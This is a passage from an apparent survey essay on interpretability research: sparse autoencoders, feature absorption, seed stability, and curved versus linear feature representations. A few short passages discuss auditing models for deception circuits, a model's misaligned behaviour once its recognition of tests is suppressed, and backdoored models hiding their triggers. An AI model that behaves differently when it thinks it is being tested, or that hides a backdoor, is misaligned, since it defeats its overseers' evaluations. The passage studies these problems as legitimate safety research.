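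Another commenter doubted that the ambitious goal makes sense. A large model contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty means ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Gao's reasons still favour choosing different projects, including slow work on small models that might not produce useful results for years. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. DeepMind's team accepts that part of the field should work this way, but thinks that too many researchers already do so because they enjoy it.

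In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six orientations in the field. They rate the pragmatic programme high on scalability and medium on robustness to deception, and the ambitious one low on scalability and high on robustness. These ratings are judgements, and the ambitious programme's high robustness rating describes what full understanding would provide if anyone achieved it. Most ambitious results so far come from small, controlled settings, and even those can need revision. As with modular addition, researchers went through three accounts of how small networks solve a broader class of algebra problems.

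The case for the ambitious programme is strongest when someone wants to show that a model is free of a problem. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. A useful tool can find a hidden objective in some models, but if it finds none in another model, that is weak evidence that none exists. The survey recommends stating exactly what an analysis covered, which requires some way of dividing a model's computation into parts and counting them.

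### Who chooses the concept

Researchers can train a probe without settling which features a model has, but they still have to decide what the probe should detect, and they do this by choosing examples. If Smith and colleagues had not noticed that question marks were more common in the harmless requests, their probe for harmful requests would partly have detected whether a request was a question. It could still have scored perfectly on similar data. Even with clean data, "harmful" means whatever the labellers took it to mean.

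Deciding which requests are harmful is much easier than defining a feature. People can settle a disagreement by reading the requests, and two companies with different policies can train two probes, all without a theory of how networks represent things. The pragmatic view seems right that monitoring a known danger doesn't require an agreed definition of a feature.

Researchers still need to know what a direction represents when they draw conclusions about the model itself. For example, the 8% rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is informative only if the vector that Lindsey's group subtracted reduced the model's recognition of tests and did little else, which a successful intervention doesn't prove.

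The choice of concepts is less visible in NLAs. To produce the summaries for the first stage of training, the researchers asked Claude to list the "4-5 most important features" that a language model would use to predict the next word. They suggested examples, such as an unclosed bracket or a formal tone, but did not define "feature". They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persisted through the later training. That training rewards reconstruction, the same kind of measure that DeepMind's team had found hard to interpret for SAEs.

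Someone also has to interpret the texts. The researchers used an automated grader to count signs that a model recognised a test. It counted "Consistent with swebench task format", which names the coding benchmark, but not a description of the model methodically analysing code. The grader's judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples, so it applied their rule reliably, but a different rule would have changed the percentage of texts counted as showing recognition.

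English also limits what an NLA can report. If AlphaFold uses a chemical structure that no chemist has named, an NLA would have to describe it in a few hundred words of existing vocabulary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry about models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect the trigger in its activations, and the researchers don't know whether an NLA would find it.

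## Whether sparse autoencoders find the units a network uses

SAE latents can give an auditor useful leads even if they aren't the variables the network itself uses. Researchers can partly test whether they are by training SAEs with different sizes and random seeds on the same activations. If the latents are the network's own variables, the SAEs should all find the same ones.

### Combining dictionaries of different sizes

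In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of true units canonical. Such a set would be unique and complete, and its units would be atomic, meaning that none breaks down into smaller ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports a test for completeness using eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The test adds single latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction improves, but if the smaller SAE already has that information, the reconstruction gets worse because it includes the same thing twice. The result depended mostly on the cosine similarity between the added latent's direction and the nearest direction in the smaller SAE, where 1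 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Latents below about 0.7 mostly improved the reconstruction, and those above it mostly made it worse.

The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that weren't closely similar to any latent in the SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, but this is only weak evidence against SAEs, since a small one has to leave something out. It is more troubling that some latents in the larger SAE were each similar to several in the smaller one, as if training had merged them. This is the opposite of feature splitting, in which one latent becomes many.

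Leask and colleagues then trained a further SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild each direction of the SAE with 49,152 latents from about four of its own 2,304 latents. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for rugby into sports, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

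This is good evidence that latents in large SAEs often have interpretable parts, but it's weaker evidence that the network uses the parts rather than the whole. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts of the Einstein direction leave out much of what distinguishes it. In Bushnaq's animal example, the elephant direction is a sum of attributes, yet some circuits use it as a unit. Leask and colleagues were uncertain whether canonical units exist. They recommended trying several SAE sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, as a pluralist would.

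### Changing only the random seed

Two SAEs of different sizes might learn different latents because of the size difference. To remove that difference, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, differed. An algorithm then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

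By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of latents with a match grew only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they weren't just noise. Agreement rose with longer training. It fell as dictionaries grew, which casts some doubt on the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues that larger dictionaries approach an ideal set of features.

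Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier findings that SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents. Those SAEs were smaller and used a ReLU with the usual sparsity penalty. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, SAEs of that type also shared more of their latents than TopK SAEs did.

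In a position paper on feature consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied that researchers can measure agreement and increase it. They paired latents in a similar way but reported the average similarity of the paired decoder directions, which was 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k directions from a dictionary, no two such sums are equal, and the data cover enough combinations. Then only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its directions. A TopK SAE that met these conditions and reconstructed its data perfectly would have to find that dictionary. SAEs on language models never reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem shows how agreement could arise but doesn't guarantee it.

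The 0.80 average and the 42% figure measure different things, and many pairs can fall below 0.7 when the average is 0.80. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match and used dictionaries twice as large, while Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design its highest agreement. In Song and colleagues' study, latents with higher similarity also had more similar descriptions. About five in six pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and a language model that compared the two latents' descriptions in a sample of these pairs rated their likeness 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs. Song and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs agreed more than ReLU ones, which conflicts with Paulo and Belrose's finding about which design is more stable. Differences in tuning may explain this.

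Song and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data, where they knew the true features. In one, the data had 80 true features and the SAE had 160 latents. The SAE recovered the true directions well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. When an SAE has more latents than there are true features, several latents can fit the same feature about equally well, and which ones do can differ between runs. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that SAEs have missed the true features.

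High agreement between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) doesn't prove that they've found the units a network uses. Well-trained SAEs with four latents should all agree on the four kinds of egg and cube, even though we assumed that the network computes with colour and shape separately.

### A stable core

Agreement varies across the latents in a dictionary. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most common had 0.96. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar one reappear in a new run. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

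Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs tended to fall within the same lower-dimensional regions of activation space. The runs may therefore find the same regions and differ only in the directions they use to describe them. If so, part of the difference comes from looking for individual directions where no particular set fits the activations better than another.

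The best recent evidence that latents correspond to something real comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations are sums of at most K features from a fixed set. They prove that if inputs exist for a rich enough variety of feature combinations, no other exact dictionary can use fewer features per input, and any exact dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many on at least one input. They also prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature should learn approximately the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones.

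In their example, a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for tree and sidewalk would serve them better, and are also useful to everyone else.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, mostly gave no overlap and never more than 15%. Some general latents disappeared as the SAEs grew and came back in still larger ones. The usual account of feature splitting, in which latents only become more specific, doesn't predict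 this.

These results make it hard to argue that latents are arbitrary products of the seed and the dictionary size. They are consistent with the seed studies if SAEs learn a stable set of common latents and many others that vary between runs. But the stable latents may not be the model's variables, since any SAE might easily find common patterns in text, however the model uses them. The uniqueness proof also requires inputs for every combination of K features, so it does not cover the example of the eggs and cubes, where no object is both red and blue. In language, too, many features exclude each other or always occur together.

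### Absorption

An SAE can make a systematic mistake when features always occur together. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this mistake and named it feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A latent seems to represent a general property, such as starting with the letter S, but doesn't activate on certain words that have the property, because more specific latents for those words represent it instead.

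The arithmetic is short. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" by two perpendicular vectors of length one, s and n. Every snake token has both properties, so its activation vector is s + n. Decoder directions must have length one, so there are two ways to rebuild this vector exactly:

separate latents: 1 × s + 1 × n, with summed activation 2

one merged latent: √2 × (s + n)/√2, with summed activation √2 ≈ 1.41

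The sparsity penalty is proportional to the summed activation, so using the merged latent reduces it by about 30%. The SAE still needs a latent with direction s for words like "sun", but that latent now has to stay off for "snake", or the reconstruction would contain s twice. The encoder can do this by subtracting the snake component from the S component before the ReLU, which gives 1 for "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "snake". Both versions of the SAE have two latents and reconstruct every token perfectly, but the version whose "starts with S" latent stays off for "snake" has the lower loss.

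The saving is the same as for the red cubes, where one latent also replaced two. Here, though, the general latent remains and looks trustworthy. A researcher who reads the texts that activate it most strongly will see only words starting with S and won't notice that "snake" is missing.

Absorption depends on one property, n, implying another, s. If n sometimes occurred without s, the merged latent would add an unwanted s to the reconstruction, and no latent could cancel it, because activations can't be negative. The SAE would then need a separate latent for n. Training a TopK SAE also favors absorption, because merging frees one of its K active latents for something else.

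Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature appear only when the first did, and changed nothing else. The first latent now switched off whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent pointed along the sum of the two features. The other two latents stayed correct. The features were single directions, sparse and few in number, as SAEs assume, so the error could only have come from the training objective.

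They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B when they asked it for the first letter of a word. One SAE had a latent that responded to most tokens starting with S but not to "short", although the model could spell that word. Another latent responded to "short" in its various forms. A linear probe had found a direction for "starts with S", and the "short" latent pointed only slightly along it, with about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent active on the token. This effect vanished when they first removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction.

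Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity could reduce absorption but did not eliminate it. SAEs with few active latents tended to have letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, and SAEs with many active latents had the opposite problem. No latent performed as well as the linear probes. An auditor monitoring a deception latent would have to worry that it fails to fire in exactly the cases where the SAE has a more specific latent.

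The evidence from Gemma is a little less conclusive than that from the toy experiment, where the data have two variables by construction. In Gemma, researchers chose "starts with S" as the property to look for. The model clearly uses a direction for it, but that doesn't establish that the model treats "short" and "starts with S" as two variables.

An SAE can also make the opposite mistake and merge specific features into a general one. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this pays if the penalty is a fixed price λ for each active latent. Suppose that k related features are active together, such as apple, banana and pear, and that each consists of a shared fruit direction plus a part of its own with length α. Using k separate latents costs kλ. One latent for fruit costs λ, plus an error of kα² for the parts it leaves out (if those parts are perpendicular). The single latent is cheaper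 when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The penalty has to exceed 2α² with two active fruits, but only α² with many. The same network could therefore seem to have a fruit feature or several features for particular fruits, depending on the penalty the researcher chose.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also check whether latents reflect what a model has learned by comparing SAEs trained on that model with SAEs trained on an untrained one. Bricken and colleagues did this for their one-layer transformer and could tell the trained and untrained versions apart. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on both versions. They scored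 each latent by having a language model write an explanation of it, then use that explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated it.

In the smaller models, latents from the random networks scored lower than latents from the trained network, but in the largest they scored about as well. When the trained model was given a new random vector for every token, so that even repetitions of a word had nothing in common, scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the random networks do so well because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time, and a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to explain.

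Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they counted how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. SAEs on trained models therefore do capture something produced by training, but the standard interpretability score does not measure it. A high score is weak evidence that a latent plays a part in any learned computation.

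Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead. Besides the SAEs whose directions had to stay near random starting points, they tested some with random directions that stayed fixed. The fixed SAEs explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored about 0.6 on a test of editing facts, against 0.73. Learning the directions therefore matters for both. But random directions could match trained ones, at 0.70, when the task was to detect a concept with a single latent. The dictionary had 73,728 latents, and in a set that large some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

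### What the reconstruction leaves out

If latents were a complete set of units, replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction would leave the model's performance unchanged. Written as a formula, the usual score, which Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, is:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_removed − L)

L is the model's ordinary loss in predicting text, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_removed is its loss without the activations. Gao and colleagues set the removed activations to zero. Setting them to their average over many texts does less harm, so it gives the SAE a harder comparison and a lower score. Leask and colleagues published both figures for their SAEs on GPT-2:

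| Latents | Loss recovered, compared with zero | Loss recovered, compared with the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 49,152 | 97.8% | 96.7% |

Each row has four times as many latents as the one before, but the improvement shrinks with each step. In the last column, the first step removes about half of the remaining loss and the last step about a fifth. Still larger dictionaries will slowly capture the rest if it consists of rare features, but the curve will level off short of 100% if it consists of things that no short sum of directions can express. With only four points on a curve that is still rising, nobody can tell which is the case.

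The averages can also hide large losses on particular tasks. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had traced the attention heads responsible, and Makelov and colleagues replaced their activations with SAE reconstructions. SAEs trained on such sentences preserved the model's preference for the right name well, but SAEs trained on general web text, the usual training data, did not.

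### Comparing latents with known variables

The task with the names also allowed a more direct comparison, because researchers already had a good idea of which variables the model uses: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from these three variables by averaging. For example, to get the vector for "the answer is John", they averaged the activations over all sentences with that answer and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They could then approximately rebuild any activation vector by adding one vector for each variable to the overall average.

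To change the answer from John to Mary, the researchers subtracted the vector for John and added the vector for Mary. They then tested whether the model gave the same output as it did with activations from a real sentence about Mary. For the SAEs, they removed one latent and added another. They didn't require a latent to match any of the known variables, but they checked how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order would otherwise pass by overwriting the whole activation.

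Ordinary ReLU SAEs did much worse than the dictionary of known variables. TopK SAEs came close to it if they were trained on the task's own sentences. SAEs whose directions stayed random did far worse, so the others had learned something relevant. The result is encouraging for TopK SAEs on a narrow task with simple, repetitive sentences, but less so for an SAE that has to cover everything a model does, since ReLU SAEs did worse when trained on general text.

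Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the three variables themselves. Their dictionary worked well and their choice fits earlier findings about the circuit, but GPT-2 may still divide the task differently. An SAE that found a different but equally accurate division could score lower for it.

### Data with known features

Only artificial data remove this doubt. The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which three of four SAE designs found few of the true directions, used features that occur independently of one another, which features in language hardly ever do. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and most belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only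 if its more general parent does.

Five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents, were trained on these data and scored on how well each latent detected the true feature nearest to it. The measure was the F1 score, which is 1 if a latent fires on exactly the inputs where the feature is present. The best design reached about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features. The SAEs therefore failed to extract all the information that a linear method could read.

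Better reconstruction didn't mean better latents. The Matryoshka SAE had the best latents even though it reconstructs relatively poorly. Its training objective also requires parts of the dictionary to work on their own. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over, reconstructed best, but their latents were poor. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because they had learned to exploit the accidental overlaps.

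Part of the shortfall comes from limited capacity, since an SAE with 4,096 latents can't represent all 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the SAE too small on purpose, because SAEs for language models are probably always too small, and a good method should still find some of the features cleanly instead of mixing them. That standard seems reasonable. Limited capacity doesn't explain absorption, because the toy SAE that showed it had exactly as many latents as there were features.

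Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis". The claim about SAEs follows for their data, because they put single-direction features into it, so the method is at fault when an SAE misses them. The claim about the hypothesis goes too far if it's about language models. There, an SAE might fail because it's a poor method for finding features that are there, because the model has no such features, or for both reasons, and the scores could look the same in each case. Since SAEs fail even under ideal conditions, not every poor result has to be blamed on the hypothesis, but their failure isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true.

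Even when activations really are sums of feature directions, SAEs trained with different seeds can agree poorly, a latent can fail to fire on some inputs that contain its feature, and the reconstruction can be incomplete. Critics therefore can't conclude from any of these failures alone that a language model lacks such features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building artificial data under rival hypotheses, including one where features lie along curved surfaces. Researchers could then see which kind of data makes SAEs fail as they do on real models.

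## Whether features are directions or curved shapes

Artificial data can show how an SAE would fail if features were curved, but not whether language models have curved features. Until 2024, the evidence for curved features came mostly from small networks. Networks trained on modular addition, for example, often arrange the numbers in a circle.

### Days of the week

Two directions at right angles also span a plane, and a plane that just holds two ordinary features side by side isn't a new kind of feature. So Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, began with a definition. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a point in a d-dimensional space to each input in some part of the data. It is reducible if one can rotate and shift the space so that the coordinates split into two groups, a and b, in one of two ways:

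- The groups are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
- The inputs fall into two sets whose points don't overlap, and b is always zero on one of them. The language of a word might be an example if each language has its own direction, since a word is usually in only one language at a time.

A feature is irreducible if neither split is possible. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, so the coordinates are never independent, and because a straight line meets the circle in at most two places.

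In the example of the eggs and cubes, this definition gives the natural answer if the four kinds are equally common. Colour and shape are then independent, so the layer splits into two one-dimensional features. But independence is a property of the data. If nearly all the cubes were red and nearly all the eggs blue, colour and shape would no longer be independent, even if the network's weights were the same. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and takes no account of interventions. They also had to replace the definition with measures of degree, because real activations are noisy.

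They used SAEs to look for such features. If several latents together represent one circle, their directions should be similar, so they grouped GPT-2's latents into 1,000 clusters and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. Three clusters produced circles, one with the days of the week in order around it, one with the months and one with the years of the 20th century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score for irreducibility.

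A circle in a plot needn't play any part in what the model does. GPT-2 has a circle for the days, but it solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29, so Engels and colleagues tested those two. They fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's token to a circle on which day α has the position

circle(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

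They then moved the model's point to the position of a different day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about that day. When they tried points across the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

This is good evidence that the models read the day from a two-dimensional part of the activations. It is weaker evidence that they do the sum by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama solves such problems with ordinary base-10 addition. That addition may use circles of its own, since Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes a module in Llama that adds numbers by manipulating circular representations of them. (Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability.)

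### Characters in a line

The best evidence that a model computes with a curve comes from a study of line breaks. Much of the text that language models train on has a fixed width, so they learn to predict where a line will end. A model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare this with the length of earlier lines. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

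A linear probe predicted the character count very well, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, even though the count is not represented as a single direction. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. The probe works because position along one direction increases with the count, just as height increases as someone climbs a spiral staircase.

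The curve solves two problems for the model. If 150 counts lay along a straight line, far enough apart to distinguish neighbours, the vectors for high counts would be much longer than those for low ones, which transformers handle badly. The model also has to compare the count with the width of the line of text, which an attention head does by applying a linear map to each vector and taking a dot product. If both quantities were single numbers along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count. With curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product largest when the line of text is almost full.

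Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the average vector for one count with the one for another changed where the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found this curve with the help of directions. They first tried probes without looking at latents and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used a variant of the SAE and found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Adding up these latents reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks. The researchers consider the curve and the latents both valid descriptions, but say that describing the model with latents carries a "complexity tax", because it turns one simple object into many pieces and interactions.

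### A car on a hill

Researchers can also test a curve by moving an activation along it. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model of mountain car, a standard simulation in which a car has to get out of a valley. The model learned to predict the next picture from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. When the researchers plotted the activation vectors for pictures of the car at different positions, the points formed a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

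The researchers fitted a curve to the string and moved the model's activation along it. In the predicted pictures, the car moved smoothly over the hill. They then moved the activation in a straight line from one position to another, as people usually do when steering a model, and the pictures became garbled. Some of the lines crossed another part of the string, and the car jumped to the position that part represented.

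Position isn't a single direction in this model, and a steering vector computed from two positions is a poor way to change it. But the experiment doesn't rule out describing position with several directions. Someone with ten latents, one for each of ten stretches of the hill, could turn each one down while turning the next one up and stay close to the curve.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made the same comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. For two activation vectors h₀ and h₁, the two paths are

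straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two vectors along the fitted curve, and s turns a position back into an activation vector. When the researchers moved from one weekday to another along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in between. Along the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* adds that some of it went to tokens that aren't days at all.

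Distance along the curve also matched differences in the model's outputs more closely than straight-line distance did. For people's ages, the distance between two activations along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the distance between the model's outputs, measured along a similar curve. The correlation was 0.36 for straight-line distance between the activations. The difference was smaller for weekdays, at 0.99 against 0.89.

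The weekday result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers drew the curve through the average activation for each day, so a path along it from Monday to Wednesday has to pass through Tuesday. The interesting question is what, if anything, the points between Monday and Tuesday represent.

### How an SAE cuts up a circle

Suppose that a network represents the date as a point on a circle with a radius of 1. An SAE can reconstruct the whole circle from four latents that point north, east, south and west, with at most two active at once. Halfway between two of them, each has an activation of 0.71, so the sum that the sparsity penalty acts on is 1.41. With twelve latents, 30 degrees apart, the sum at the halfway point is only 1.04. In general, for neighbouring latents separated by an angle φ, it is

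1 / cos(φ/2)

The penalty therefore favours dividing the circle into more, shorter arcs, if the dictionary has room and the encoder can separate them. Each latent then responds to a few weeks of the year. One might be labelled "Christmas shopping" and another "tax returns", and someone reading a million labels would have no reason to connect them.

In a real example from Goodfire, one curve orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 latents that reconstruct it have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", statistical correlation, human evolutionary history, and the sides of triangles. None of the labels is about rhyme, although many involve the letters "or". One latent is for tokens that start with "Mor", as is the supposed Morocco latent that Ronge and colleagues found in another SAE. If such latents are parts of a representation of how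 words sound, their behaviour makes more sense than their labels suggest, but nobody has shown this for the Morocco latent.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (May 2026) distinguishes three ways for an SAE to represent a curve:

- In shattering, each point has its own latent.
- In compact capture, a few latents work together as coordinates for the whole curve.
- In dilution, a moderate number of latents each cover a region, and the regions overlap.

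On artificial data, the outcome depended on how many latents the SAE could use at once. SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution. For example, a latent for cold weather covered one end of a temperature curve, and a latent for extreme heat covered the other. The full paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, reports that five SAE designs all needed many more latents than a curve had dimensions. Some latents did not cover a single arc of a curve. On the curve for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they fired on one year in each decade.

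This doesn't mean that the curve is lost. The researchers recorded which latents fired on each input and fitted a model of how they depend on one another:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it fires overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Latents with strong links of either kind form a group, and the researchers plotted the activations in the space that each group spans. This recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they hadn't been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific writing. The similarity of the latents' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, didn't separate the groups clearly. The researchers consider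 their method a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things and blur the groups.

They also suggest that curves could explain why SAEs with different seeds disagree, since an SAE can divide a circle into twelve arcs starting at any point. That would explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable latents in the same regions from run to run. But those latents mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns, which don't seem to be segments of a smooth variable.

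The design of an SAE also affects which concepts it can capture. *Projecting Assumptions* explains that a latent in a ReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. In a test with artificial clusters, ReLU latents scored at most 0.5 out of 1 on a cluster that no such boundary could separate from the rest. A TopK SAE divides the space by angle and uses the same number of latents, K, for every input, so it works poorly when concepts differ in their number of dimensions. In a second test, it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

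The same researchers then designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. It measures how far an activation is from a set of learned reference points and can use as many latents as needed. It scored 1 on the cluster that the ReLU SAE had failed on. But SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and the researchers don't claim it is the best design for every purpose.

### In defence of directions

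Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that *Toy Models of Superposition* had merged two claims in its definition of a linear representation. The first is that each feature has a single dimension, and the second is that features behave linearly, meaning that a network combines them by adding their vectors and represents a stronger feature with a longer vector. Olah thinks the second claim matters much more. Researchers would have to rethink how to read a network's weights if it were false, but most of their methods need little change if only the first is false.

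A circle can satisfy the second claim. Each point on it lies in some direction from the centre, and moving further in that direction can represent the same thing more strongly. A probe for Tuesday will still find a direction for Tuesday. Olah therefore describes a multi-dimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional ones, none of them privileged. Engels and colleagues also kept the idea that activations are sums, but replaced each feature's direction with a small matrix that can hold several dimensions. They retitled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

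Part of the dispute is about the word "linear". In a talk called *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the speaker describes setting out to learn whether the linear representation hypothesis is true, but soon asking what it means instead. The literature contained at least three answers.

The choice of description also affects what one expects to find. Someone who thinks of the days of the week as seven separate directions has no reason to expect anything between them. Olah proposed checking whether a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for a continuous feature.

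### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

Engels and colleagues' results seemed to pass this test. In Mistral, adding "very early" to a day moved its point slightly towards the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but drew the opposite conclusion.

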